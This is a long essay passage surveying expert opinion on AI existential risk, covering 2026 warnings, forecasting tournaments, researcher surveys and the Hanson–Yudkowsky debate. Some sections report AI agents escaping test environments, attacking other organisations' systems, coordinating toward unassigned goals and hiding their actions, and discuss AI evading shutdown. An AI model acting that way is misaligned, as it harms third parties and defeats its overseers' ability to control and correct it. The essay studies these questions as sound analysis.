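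These people are a poor sample of laboratory staff, because Palisade was looking for worried researchers and most of those in Zeteo's list were replying to Coxon within three days. Speaking out is easier once someone else has done it, so nine warnings in a week are not independent changes of mind. Coxon himself said that senior people had been expressing fear in private while choosing sensible-sounding words for the press. If he was right, much of the change in September was in how openly people spoke, as Russell had reported about his colleagues a decade earlier.

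Paul Christiano's statement is more useful for measuring change because he attached numbers and dates to it. He once led alignment work at OpenAI and later led safety at the US government's AI institute. He also helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*), so he has worried about AI accidents for at least ten years. When he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit on 9 September, he wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which he estimated at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

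Those two figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. If humanity gets through the first year, the chance of catastrophe over the next two has to be about 11.5%, or roughly 6% a year, for the total to reach 15%. By mid-November he had gone further and put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, according to Patel (2026), in the podcast *Paul Christiano*.

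Christiano's estimate rose from 4% to 10% in ten weeks, but this may exaggerate how much his view changed, because the wording differs slightly between the two estimates and he had warned in September that his numbers were not precise or stable. Still, he was describing a danger in the next year or two, whereas most ESPAI participants were imagining a world decades away.

### The reasons they gave

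Many who became more worried mention the speed of progress. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, says AI has surprised her every few months no matter how often she updates her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, spent three years measuring what AI can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Both are admitting that they forecast badly, as did most of the forecasters Todd assessed. But fast progress alone supports only the premises that people can build much more capable AI and may do so soon.

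A second reason is that AI has begun to do AI research, and Christiano gives the fullest version of this argument. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate AI research completely within 18 months, although he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, each improvement in methods would also provide more and better automated researchers, a feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965. If the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and the shortage of computing power, Christiano expects more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He calls the evidence that it will be strong enough very uncertain.

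The third reason is the behaviour of AI agents, which in the summer of 2026 escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' computer systems. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio stresses that the agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. Christiano sees the incidents as evidence that training an agent to get as much reward as it can may give it reasons to undermine human control and hide what it has done, which had long seemed possible in theory. The incidents therefore bear on the premises about power-seeking and failed control, of which ESPAI had found researchers least convinced.

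None of the three reasons directly supports the last premise, that a failure could be irreversible. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whose change of mind is one of the clearest by a sceptic, also stops short of accepting that premise. He had been prominent among those who thought worries about loss of control were misplaced, but in September 2026 he wrote that the evidence since GPT-4 had shown people like him to be wrong and that the danger was becoming more likely. He still doubts that AI will cause human extinction, mainly because he believes people are resilient, and he says that this is not a technical forecast. The LessWrong commentary *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* includes his post among several similar admissions. Changing his position meant contradicting his own published work, and he said exactly which part of the argument he now accepts.

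### Who became less worried?

Some experts have become less worried. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. For the lower figure, he assumed no further progress on alignment. In December 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current methods to be enough.

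Their reasons, which Transformer reported in May, concern alignment more than speed. In the 2010s researchers expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error in simulations, where it might never encounter human values. Language models instead learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, which Garriga-Alonso thinks gives them a fairly good understanding of human values. He also argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, since models improve gradually and cost a great deal to build. In his view, developers can therefore fail many times and learn from each failure. Dalrymple found current models better aligned than he had expected and is hopeful about using AI to supervise AI.

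This evidence counts against the fifth premise, that developers may fail to control their systems, and Hinton's and Bengio's reasons for worry don't address that evidence. The usual reply is that today's systems are easier to control than more capable ones would be. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that developers can improve their safeguards gradually, but said that the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models weren't really superhuman yet. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months later. Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso had both reached their views before the agents escaped that summer, and that kind of event could test those views.

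Dalrymple, a leading safety researcher, has drastically cut his estimate of the chance of extinction, but it is still at least one in twenty, about the same as the ESPAI median.

### Those who did not move

LeCun, who has left Meta and now runs a company called AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He had looked at the incidents with agents, and they hadn't changed his mind. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and that the companies had built leaky enclosures for them because they don't understand computer security.

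LeCun and Bengio interpret the same events differently. If poor security was the whole cause, better engineering will prevent a repeat. But a worried researcher can accept that the enclosures were badly built and still ask why the agents took the opportunity. "Exactly what they've been asked to do" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Russell argues that a machine can be dangerous by doing exactly what someone asked.

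Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause but rejects the warning of extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, written the week Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026) said that AI is already doing harm and that Coxon was in a good position to report what his colleagues think. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, but he doesn't believe machines are trying to take over now or will soon. He also says he has never seen a careful explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill every last person. He would therefore accept the first premise and mainly doubt the fourth and sixth. He and Lazar agree about extinction, although they disagree about how serious the loss of control has become.

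Andrew Ng, who sat on the 2009 AAAI panel and later co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said in response to the May 2023 statement that he couldn't see how AI posed a meaningful risk of extinction. He expected AI to help people deal with pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and wanted it to progress faster. That June, he also held public conversations with Hinton and Bengio to understand why they disagreed with him. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun in a public debate against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in June 2023 on whether AI is an existential threat. Ng and Mitchell made these statements before AI could do much research or act for long on its own, so they are weak evidence of what either would say about 2026 systems.

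### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. In 2023 Ng accused some large companies of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Marcus says investors put in billions more each time somebody announces that AI will kill everyone. LeCun agrees that the warnings do harm but calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because they frighten the public and damage the industry.

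One way to test the accusation of self-interest is to look at what each person stood to gain or lose. Hinton left his employer before he began speaking freely, although at 75 he had less of his career left to give up. Bengio is a professor and was not selling a chatbot in 2023. He has since founded a non-profit to develop safer AI, which may benefit from public alarm, but he gave his warnings before he founded it.

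Coxon gave up more. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares, and that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so a financial motive isn't completely ruled out, but his post accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which would be an odd way to promote it. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared what the pressure to race would do later. If he were inventing a scandal, he would probably have made a stronger accusation.

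Those who stayed have reasons both to warn about AI risk and to play it down. Their shares may rise if warnings make AI look powerful, and fall if governments respond by slowing the companies down. Safety researchers have more influence when people think their problem matters. But the staff Palisade interviewed said that laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving, but unlike Coxon, he had not given it up.

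The companies' conduct is more open to suspicion than their researchers' beliefs. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors could enforce. In the same week, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If Bores is right, OpenAI was lobbying against something close to what Pachocki was asking for. That would be evidence that the company doesn't act on his warning, but not that he is insincere.

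Anthropic's stock-market flotation is ambiguous too. The company planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. It doesn't seem to have deterred many buyers. Anthropic had its new shareholders by 20 November, and Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarked that Amodei had warned them. Marcus could therefore be right that alarm has made the companies richer, even if the people raising it are sincere, as he thinks at least some are.

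The same test applies to the people who are not worried. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and LeCun is building a new AI company, AMI Labs. But LeCun was already calling such fears science fiction in 2015, so AMI Labs can't be the reason for his view, just as a seat on OpenAI's board can't be the reason for Christiano's.

Sincere warnings can still be wrong. Marcus points out that people who know how to train a model may know little about wars or societies, and that knowledge matters a great deal for judging whether humanity could recover from a failure. Sincerity also doesn't show how far the companies are prepared to act. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models that month, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving,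 who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' idea of pacing the frontier amounted to "don't speed up a lot".

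## Do experts come to agree once they have studied the arguments?

Bengio knew the arguments for years before ChatGPT changed his mind, so studying them had not been enough on its own, but one person's history is weak evidence. Careful study should make sceptical experts more worried if the risk argument is sound and reassure worried experts if it is weak, so either way the two sides should end up closer together. Researchers have tested this by having people who disagree spend weeks examining each other's reasoning, and by checking whether experts who know more about the subject worry more.

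### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the merged teams debated again before everyone gave a final forecast. Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write persuasive arguments.

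AI experts and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament did not persuade each other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every danger in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI. Some of the gap may therefore exist because people who work on a danger generally tend to rate it highly.

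Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and thought a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another saw team discussion decline over the months.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results AI went on to achieve, while superforecasters had given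 9%, 7% and 20%. Experts also expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035, but it did so in 2025. So the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction did not come from better foresight about AI's abilities. Like the forecasts Todd scored, though, these results are weak evidence about which group judged the danger better.

### Eight weeks of argument

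The institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 to find out whether more time and better opponents would help. In this kind of study, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The sceptics read a long series of essays arguing for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to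 summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year. The definition leaves out a future in which billions of people live permanently under AI's control, which many writers would count as an existential catastrophe.

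At the start the median sceptic gave 0.10% and the median concerned participant gave 25%. After eight weeks the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The gap had shrunk by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group had come down, and the arguments explain little even of that. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited the attention that governments and the public were giving to AI after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought an AI takeover short of catastrophe more likely, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five went up and four went down. (Another went up only to correct a typing error.)

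Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best three arguments on each side, the sceptics and the concerned group each gave arguments for the other side that closely matched that side's own. Being able to list an argument is a fairly low standard, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. Still, 80 hours is far more than most AI researchers will ever spend on the question.

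The choice of participants is a bigger limitation. The sceptics had already taken part in a tournament designed to persuade people, and their estimates at the end were below 1%. The concerned participants were included because others trusted them to defend their view. People whom the arguments could easily sway, in either direction, were therefore unlikely to take part. The collaboration shows that committed, well-informed people can study each other's case and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100, but not how an ordinary machine-learning researcher would respond to the same 80 hours.

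### Looking for cruxes

Participants spent much of their time searching for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes that would have answers by 2030, and they scored each one by how far its answer could be expected to move people. An event that would terrify everybody but that nobody expects scores poorly. From about 250 ideas they chose more than 30 for forecasting. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen then follows from

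P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(U | not C),

where U is an existential catastrophe by 2100 and C is the event in the crux.

The crux that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The effect was small. For example, "Yael", who was concerned, gave a 22.9% chance of catastrophe, and "Blake", a sceptic, gave 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If testers did not, Yael would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Their combined forecast was a 22% chance that testers would find these abilities, so the gap they should expect afterwards is 0.22 × 30.3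 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point smaller than at the start.

Blake was more stubborn than most sceptics on this question. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening. Sceptics generally said that theoretical arguments did little to persuade them and that a real demonstration would do more. Seth Lazar's change of mind in September 2026 fits this pattern, since he cited evidence from AI's behaviour. Asking the same 22 people again could show whether that summer's incidents with AI agents changed their views. People don't always know what will change their minds. The concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention to AI.

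Other impressive events, even surprising ones, would hardly change either group's view of the risk or bring the two closer together. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20%. AI solved several famous ones in 2026. But the sceptics had said that such a success would put their estimate of the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group had said it would make them slightly less worried.

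Some answers would push the two sides further apart. One crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, would halve their estimates by 2030. If they did, the typical concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates at all, and one explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The sceptics would learn more if superforecasters changed their minds. People who reason this way would probably have been unmoved by the warnings that Christiano and Nanda gave in 2026.

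### What keeps the two sides apart

Both groups thought the first premise of the risk argument was very likely true. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to surpass people at everything that matters, how often it would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and powerful systems that nobody deploys widely.

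Part of the dispute is therefore about dates. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being. The table gives each group's median probability that AI will cause at least one of them. (Medians need not add up to 100%.)

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
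| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The two groups give similar estimates of the risk from AI over the next thousand years, and several sceptics said their own estimates were uncomfortably high. But the estimates are similar only when milder disasters are counted together with extinction. The concerned group put the chance that AI will deliberately cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the sceptics put it at 0.02%.

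Rosenberg and colleagues think some of the remaining gap has little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that clever theories about the future usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continent. The two sides also disagreed about whether safety or disaster is the default if nobody does anything special. Dr. Maren arrived at a 5% chance of catastrophe by multiplying the chances of five things going wrong. A concerned participant might reverse her list and say that people must get five things right. If each has a 55% chance, humanity has about a 5% chance of surviving, so the chance of catastrophe is about 95%. Neither calculation is a mistake in itself, and eight weeks of discussion gave participants little new evidence about which default is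 right.

### Do AI researchers know the arguments?

Most of the sceptics in the collaboration were not AI researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and asked how well they knew the ideas behind the risk argument. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

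Many respondents to Field's survey did not know the basic terms. For instrumental convergence, 63% had at most heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which understates their knowledge. For scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 58% had at most heard the name, and for the alignment problem itself, 33%. Some respondents may have known the ideas without knowing the terms. Although most did not know what instrumental convergence was, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

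Field found that answers formed two clusters. In one, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", people who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AI off. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected AI to seek self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many respondents held some beliefs from each cluster. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

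Respondents who knew more about safety were somewhat less dismissive. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. His correlations offer only modest support for this. Knowing instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Knowing any of the three safety concepts had almost no relation to whether a respondent thought researchers should be concerned. The safety researchers alone could also have produced much of the link, since they knew the terms and strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. Most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work.

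Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly gave each participant one of four short readings: a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the magazine article shifted them about as much as the warnings did. Random assignment is the right method because it makes the groups alike before they read, but only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each reading, and they read for less than five minutes. An experiment this small could have missed a fairly large effect.

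An hour of argument can change some people's views of AI existential risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people at a Harvard talk that Soares, MIRI's president, gave in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The respondents had chosen to attend, and most worked outside universities, so the results reflect the views of a sympathetic public rather than those of AI researchers.

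### Laboratories and universities

Where researchers work may affect their views as much as what they read. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Those proportions partly reflect recruitment, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people, looking for those who had published on the subject, and asked early participants to recommend others who had thought deeply about it.

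Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from existing coding tools to AI that does research alone, while academics more often thought this would require new breakthroughs. One doctoral student doubted that the language models of the time could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. AI's solutions to famous open problems in 2026 weaken the student's doubt about what models can produce. They weaken the point about prediction less, since mathematicians can check a proof without predicting its influence.

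Participants gave several explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they had seen arguments against fast progress fail one after another, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. In universities, raising the subject could harm a career. One participant said that people who did so risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned the fear of losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. These accounts suggest that many academics have had little reason to study the arguments, rather than that they have studied and rejected them.

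Other participants gave explanations less flattering to the companies. "Deep believers" often leave universities to join these companies, which would therefore employ many believers even if working there changed nobody's mind. The companies also depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. With 25 interviews, Field and colleagues could not measure how much each explanation contributes.

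### What specialists believe

AI safety specialists have studied the arguments for longer than anyone else, and they have not converged on a probability of catastrophe. At a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in 2008, the median attendee gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The median among the 44 who replied was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published.

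The figures of 5%, 30% and 25% can't be read as a trend, because the three questions describe different outcomes. The first covers only extinction caused by superintelligence this century. Bensinger's has no deadline, and it includes futures in which people live well but miss most of what they could have achieved. One respondent told him that counting such futures would raise the answer. The summit's question falls between the two, and attendees disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought that disempowerment might not be bad.

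The choice of respondents and the form of the question can matter just as much. In 2020 another team had surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations about existential catastrophe from AI, including deliberate misuse. That question covered more causes than Bensinger's, so the answers should have been higher, but the median was 10%. Bensinger's respondents included more of his MIRI colleagues, and the median among MIRI respondents was 70%, compared with 26% among those at OpenAI. Bensinger also let people write any probability, while the earlier survey offered a menu with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%.

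Estimates vary widely even within one survey. The middle half of estimates from the summit's attendees ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Bensinger had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations to give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to one of his two questions. Only 11 of the 19 who fitted that description did so. People who have studied the subject for a long time still reach very different conclusions, although specialists rarely call the risk negligible. The lowest estimate at the summit, 5%, equals the median among AI researchers in general.

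### Does study persuade, or do the worried choose to study?

Specialists worry more than other AI researchers, and people who know the vocabulary of AI safety worry slightly more than people who don't. Studying the arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

If researchers who are already worried about extinction are more likely to study the arguments, worry can be much more common among those who have studied them, even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and that half of these study the arguments, compared with 5% of the other 900. Then 50 of the 95 who studied the arguments are worried (53%), compared with 50 of the 905 who didn't (5.5%). A survey would find worry more than nine times as common among those who had studied the arguments. The results would look much the same if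 the 95 had started out no more worried than everyone else and studying the arguments had persuaded about half of them.

Some less worried specialists also leave the field, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso did, which raises the average worry of those who remain. Sceptics who read one article, find it weak and never return to the subject don't appear in any survey of specialists. Selection also affects the unworried group, because academics who expect ridicule for discussing superintelligence have a reason not to look into it.

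A better study would randomly assign experts to study the arguments instead of letting them choose. Researchers could recruit a random sample of people who publish at leading AI conferences, pay them well enough that most accept, and record their risk estimates before they begin. Half would spend 30 hours on the best writing for and against the risk argument, and the other half would spend the same time on an unrelated topic in AI. If studying the arguments persuades people, the first group's estimates should rise compared with the second's. The two groups should stay alike if the link comes only from who chooses to study. The analysis would have to include anyone who drops out, because those who find the arguments silly may be the first to leave.

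Such a study would be expensive but feasible. In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% of AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The study would need about 380 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 38% to 48%. At $100 an hour, the participants' time would cost a little over $2 million. Asking everyone again a year later would show whether any change lasted.

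The researchers could learn more by adding two groups, one that reads only the case for concern and one that reads only the case against. If each of these groups moved towards the side it had read, while the group that read both sides did not change its views, then much everyday persuasion would depend on which side people hear. If concern rose among those who read both sides, that would be better evidence for the risk argument, though a well-written argument can persuade careful readers and still be wrong.

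## Does disagreement count if the critic has not studied the argument?

Many AI researchers who doubt the risk argument have never studied it closely. Their doubt might still be good evidence against the argument, since they know a great deal about AI, or it might be very weak evidence. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this online in November 2009, three months after the AAAI panel reported its scepticism.

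### The exchange of 2009

Hanson asked why most academic experts who had considered Yudkowsky's main arguments about Friendly AI did not accept his main claims. He meant experts in AI and in long-term economic growth, and he based this on informal conversations with people he preferred not to name. Yudkowsky rejected the premise, saying he knew of no academic outside Hanson and Nick Bostrom's circle who had even tried to consider the arguments. He later remembered two more, Stephen Omohundro and Peter Cheeseman.

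Yudkowsky said he would take a critic seriously if they offered a *modular analysis*, breaking an argument into separate claims and assessing each one. His example was David Chalmers, who had begun to do this in a talk. If Chalmers had reached a different conclusion about how fast AI would improve, Yudkowsky would have thought it deserved a serious reply, but only on the parts Chalmers had analysed. Yudkowsky expected most academics to make snap judgments, which he felt little need to explain.

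Hanson then appealed to the AAAI panel. Horvitz and Selman had reported that its members "reviewed prior writings and thinking" about an intelligence explosion, so Hanson found it hard to believe they had missed the basic idea. Yudkowsky answered that the report listed no arguments, and said that "Show me your reasons" was not much to ask. He respected Horvitz but had no evidence that the panellists had done more than exchange first impressions. He also wondered why Hanson, who was usually cynical about academics, trusted them on a subject they could gain status by dismissing.

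Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had not written up his key arguments in a compact form and submitted them to standard journals, and had not asked anyone on the panel for their reasons. In Hanson's view, Yudkowsky was waiting for Horvitz to come to him, which ensured that no conversation took place, and then used the lack of conversation as grounds for ignoring the panel. Yudkowsky said he expected senior researchers to ignore him whatever he did. He said that if Horvitz did come with questions, he would send the book chapter he had published in 2008 and put his blog posts in order.

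Both complaints were fair. The panel's report gave almost none of its reasoning, and Yudkowsky could have emailed Horvitz to ask for it.

### Testing the two principles

Hanson soon stated his principle in general terms in *Contrarian Excuses*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that contrarian views are less accurate on average than standard views, so a neutral outsider should usually give them a lower probability. A contrarian who wants more credence should point to some outward sign that people like him tend to be right. Saying that the experts are biased isn't enough, because contrarians have biases too.

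Anyone who followed this principle in 2009 would have accepted the panel's verdict and begun to worry only around 2023, when Hinton and Bengio did. That is defensible, since AI had improved a great deal in between. But people who only defer to experts can't learn anything before the experts do, and if the experts defer to one another, nobody will look into the matter.

The panel's opinion may also have deserved less deference than Hanson gave it. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases. A forecast about an unprecedented event is a judgment under uncertainty, so this evidence applies to the panel's opinion, but it also counts against Yudkowsky's forecasts.

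Hanson's principle is milder than dismissal. He allowed that a contrarian view might be probable enough "to warrant further investigation", which here means accepting that the risk argument is worth researching. He later advised contrarians to choose unusual questions and not to defend unusual answers, according to a summary by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, *Contrarian on Questions*. A researcher in 2009 could have followed this advice by studying how to control a very capable machine while accepting the panel's odds that nobody would soon need to. Ten years later, Hanson still opposed a large effort. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people would know more about the problem later and that resources spent on it now had other uses.

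The trouble with Yudkowsky's principle is that the defenders of any unpopular theory can use it. Few astronomers who reject astrology have studied it, and most people who have studied it believe in it. Hanson's post lists the complaint that critics have not studied the theory among the excuses contrarians make. Advocates have more patience for the details of their theory than critics do, so they will outnumber critics among the people who have studied it. If critics read everything, the advocates can write more, or say that the critics have the wrong training.

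Critics who have studied the argument may still have their disagreement dismissed. In the 2009 discussion, one participant on Yudkowsky's side said that people with roughly Hanson's position disagreed mainly because they were attracted to libertarianism, even though Yudkowsky himself said Hanson had considered the arguments.

Yudkowsky applied his standard to both sides, dismissing enthusiasts who said superintelligence would come soon and do no wrong as readily as people who said it would never come. To be consistent, he would also have to discount people who are worried but have done no analysis. That would exclude some signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, and many of the ESPAI participants who gave a 5% chance of catastrophe after thinking very little about the subject.

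A better standard would require critics to understand the claim they reject and explain why, but not to read everything else. A physicist can reject a perpetual-motion machine without studying its gears, because conservation of energy rules out every design. Similarly, a researcher who could show that AI will never greatly surpass people would not need an opinion on instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Chalmers.

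This standard would also require advocates to set out their claims where the relevant experts will read them. Chalmers did so in an academic paper in 2010, and Bostrom did so in a book in 2014. Experts who have since rejected the whole argument without saying which premise fails have had less excuse than the panel had.

### Aumann's theorem

Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew a result that seems to rule out disagreements like theirs. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then their current probabilities must be equal. A prior is the probability a person gives before learning anything in particular. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

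The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives event *A* a probability of *q*₁ and Ben gives it *q*₂. Let *P* be the set of possible situations that their common knowledge leaves open. Ann may have much more detailed information, but in every situation within *P* she would give *q*₁, so her average over the whole of *P* is also *q*₁. In terms of the prior *p*,

p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P).

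The same reasoning for Ben gives *p*(*A* and *P*) = *q*₂ × *p*(*P*). They have the same prior, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

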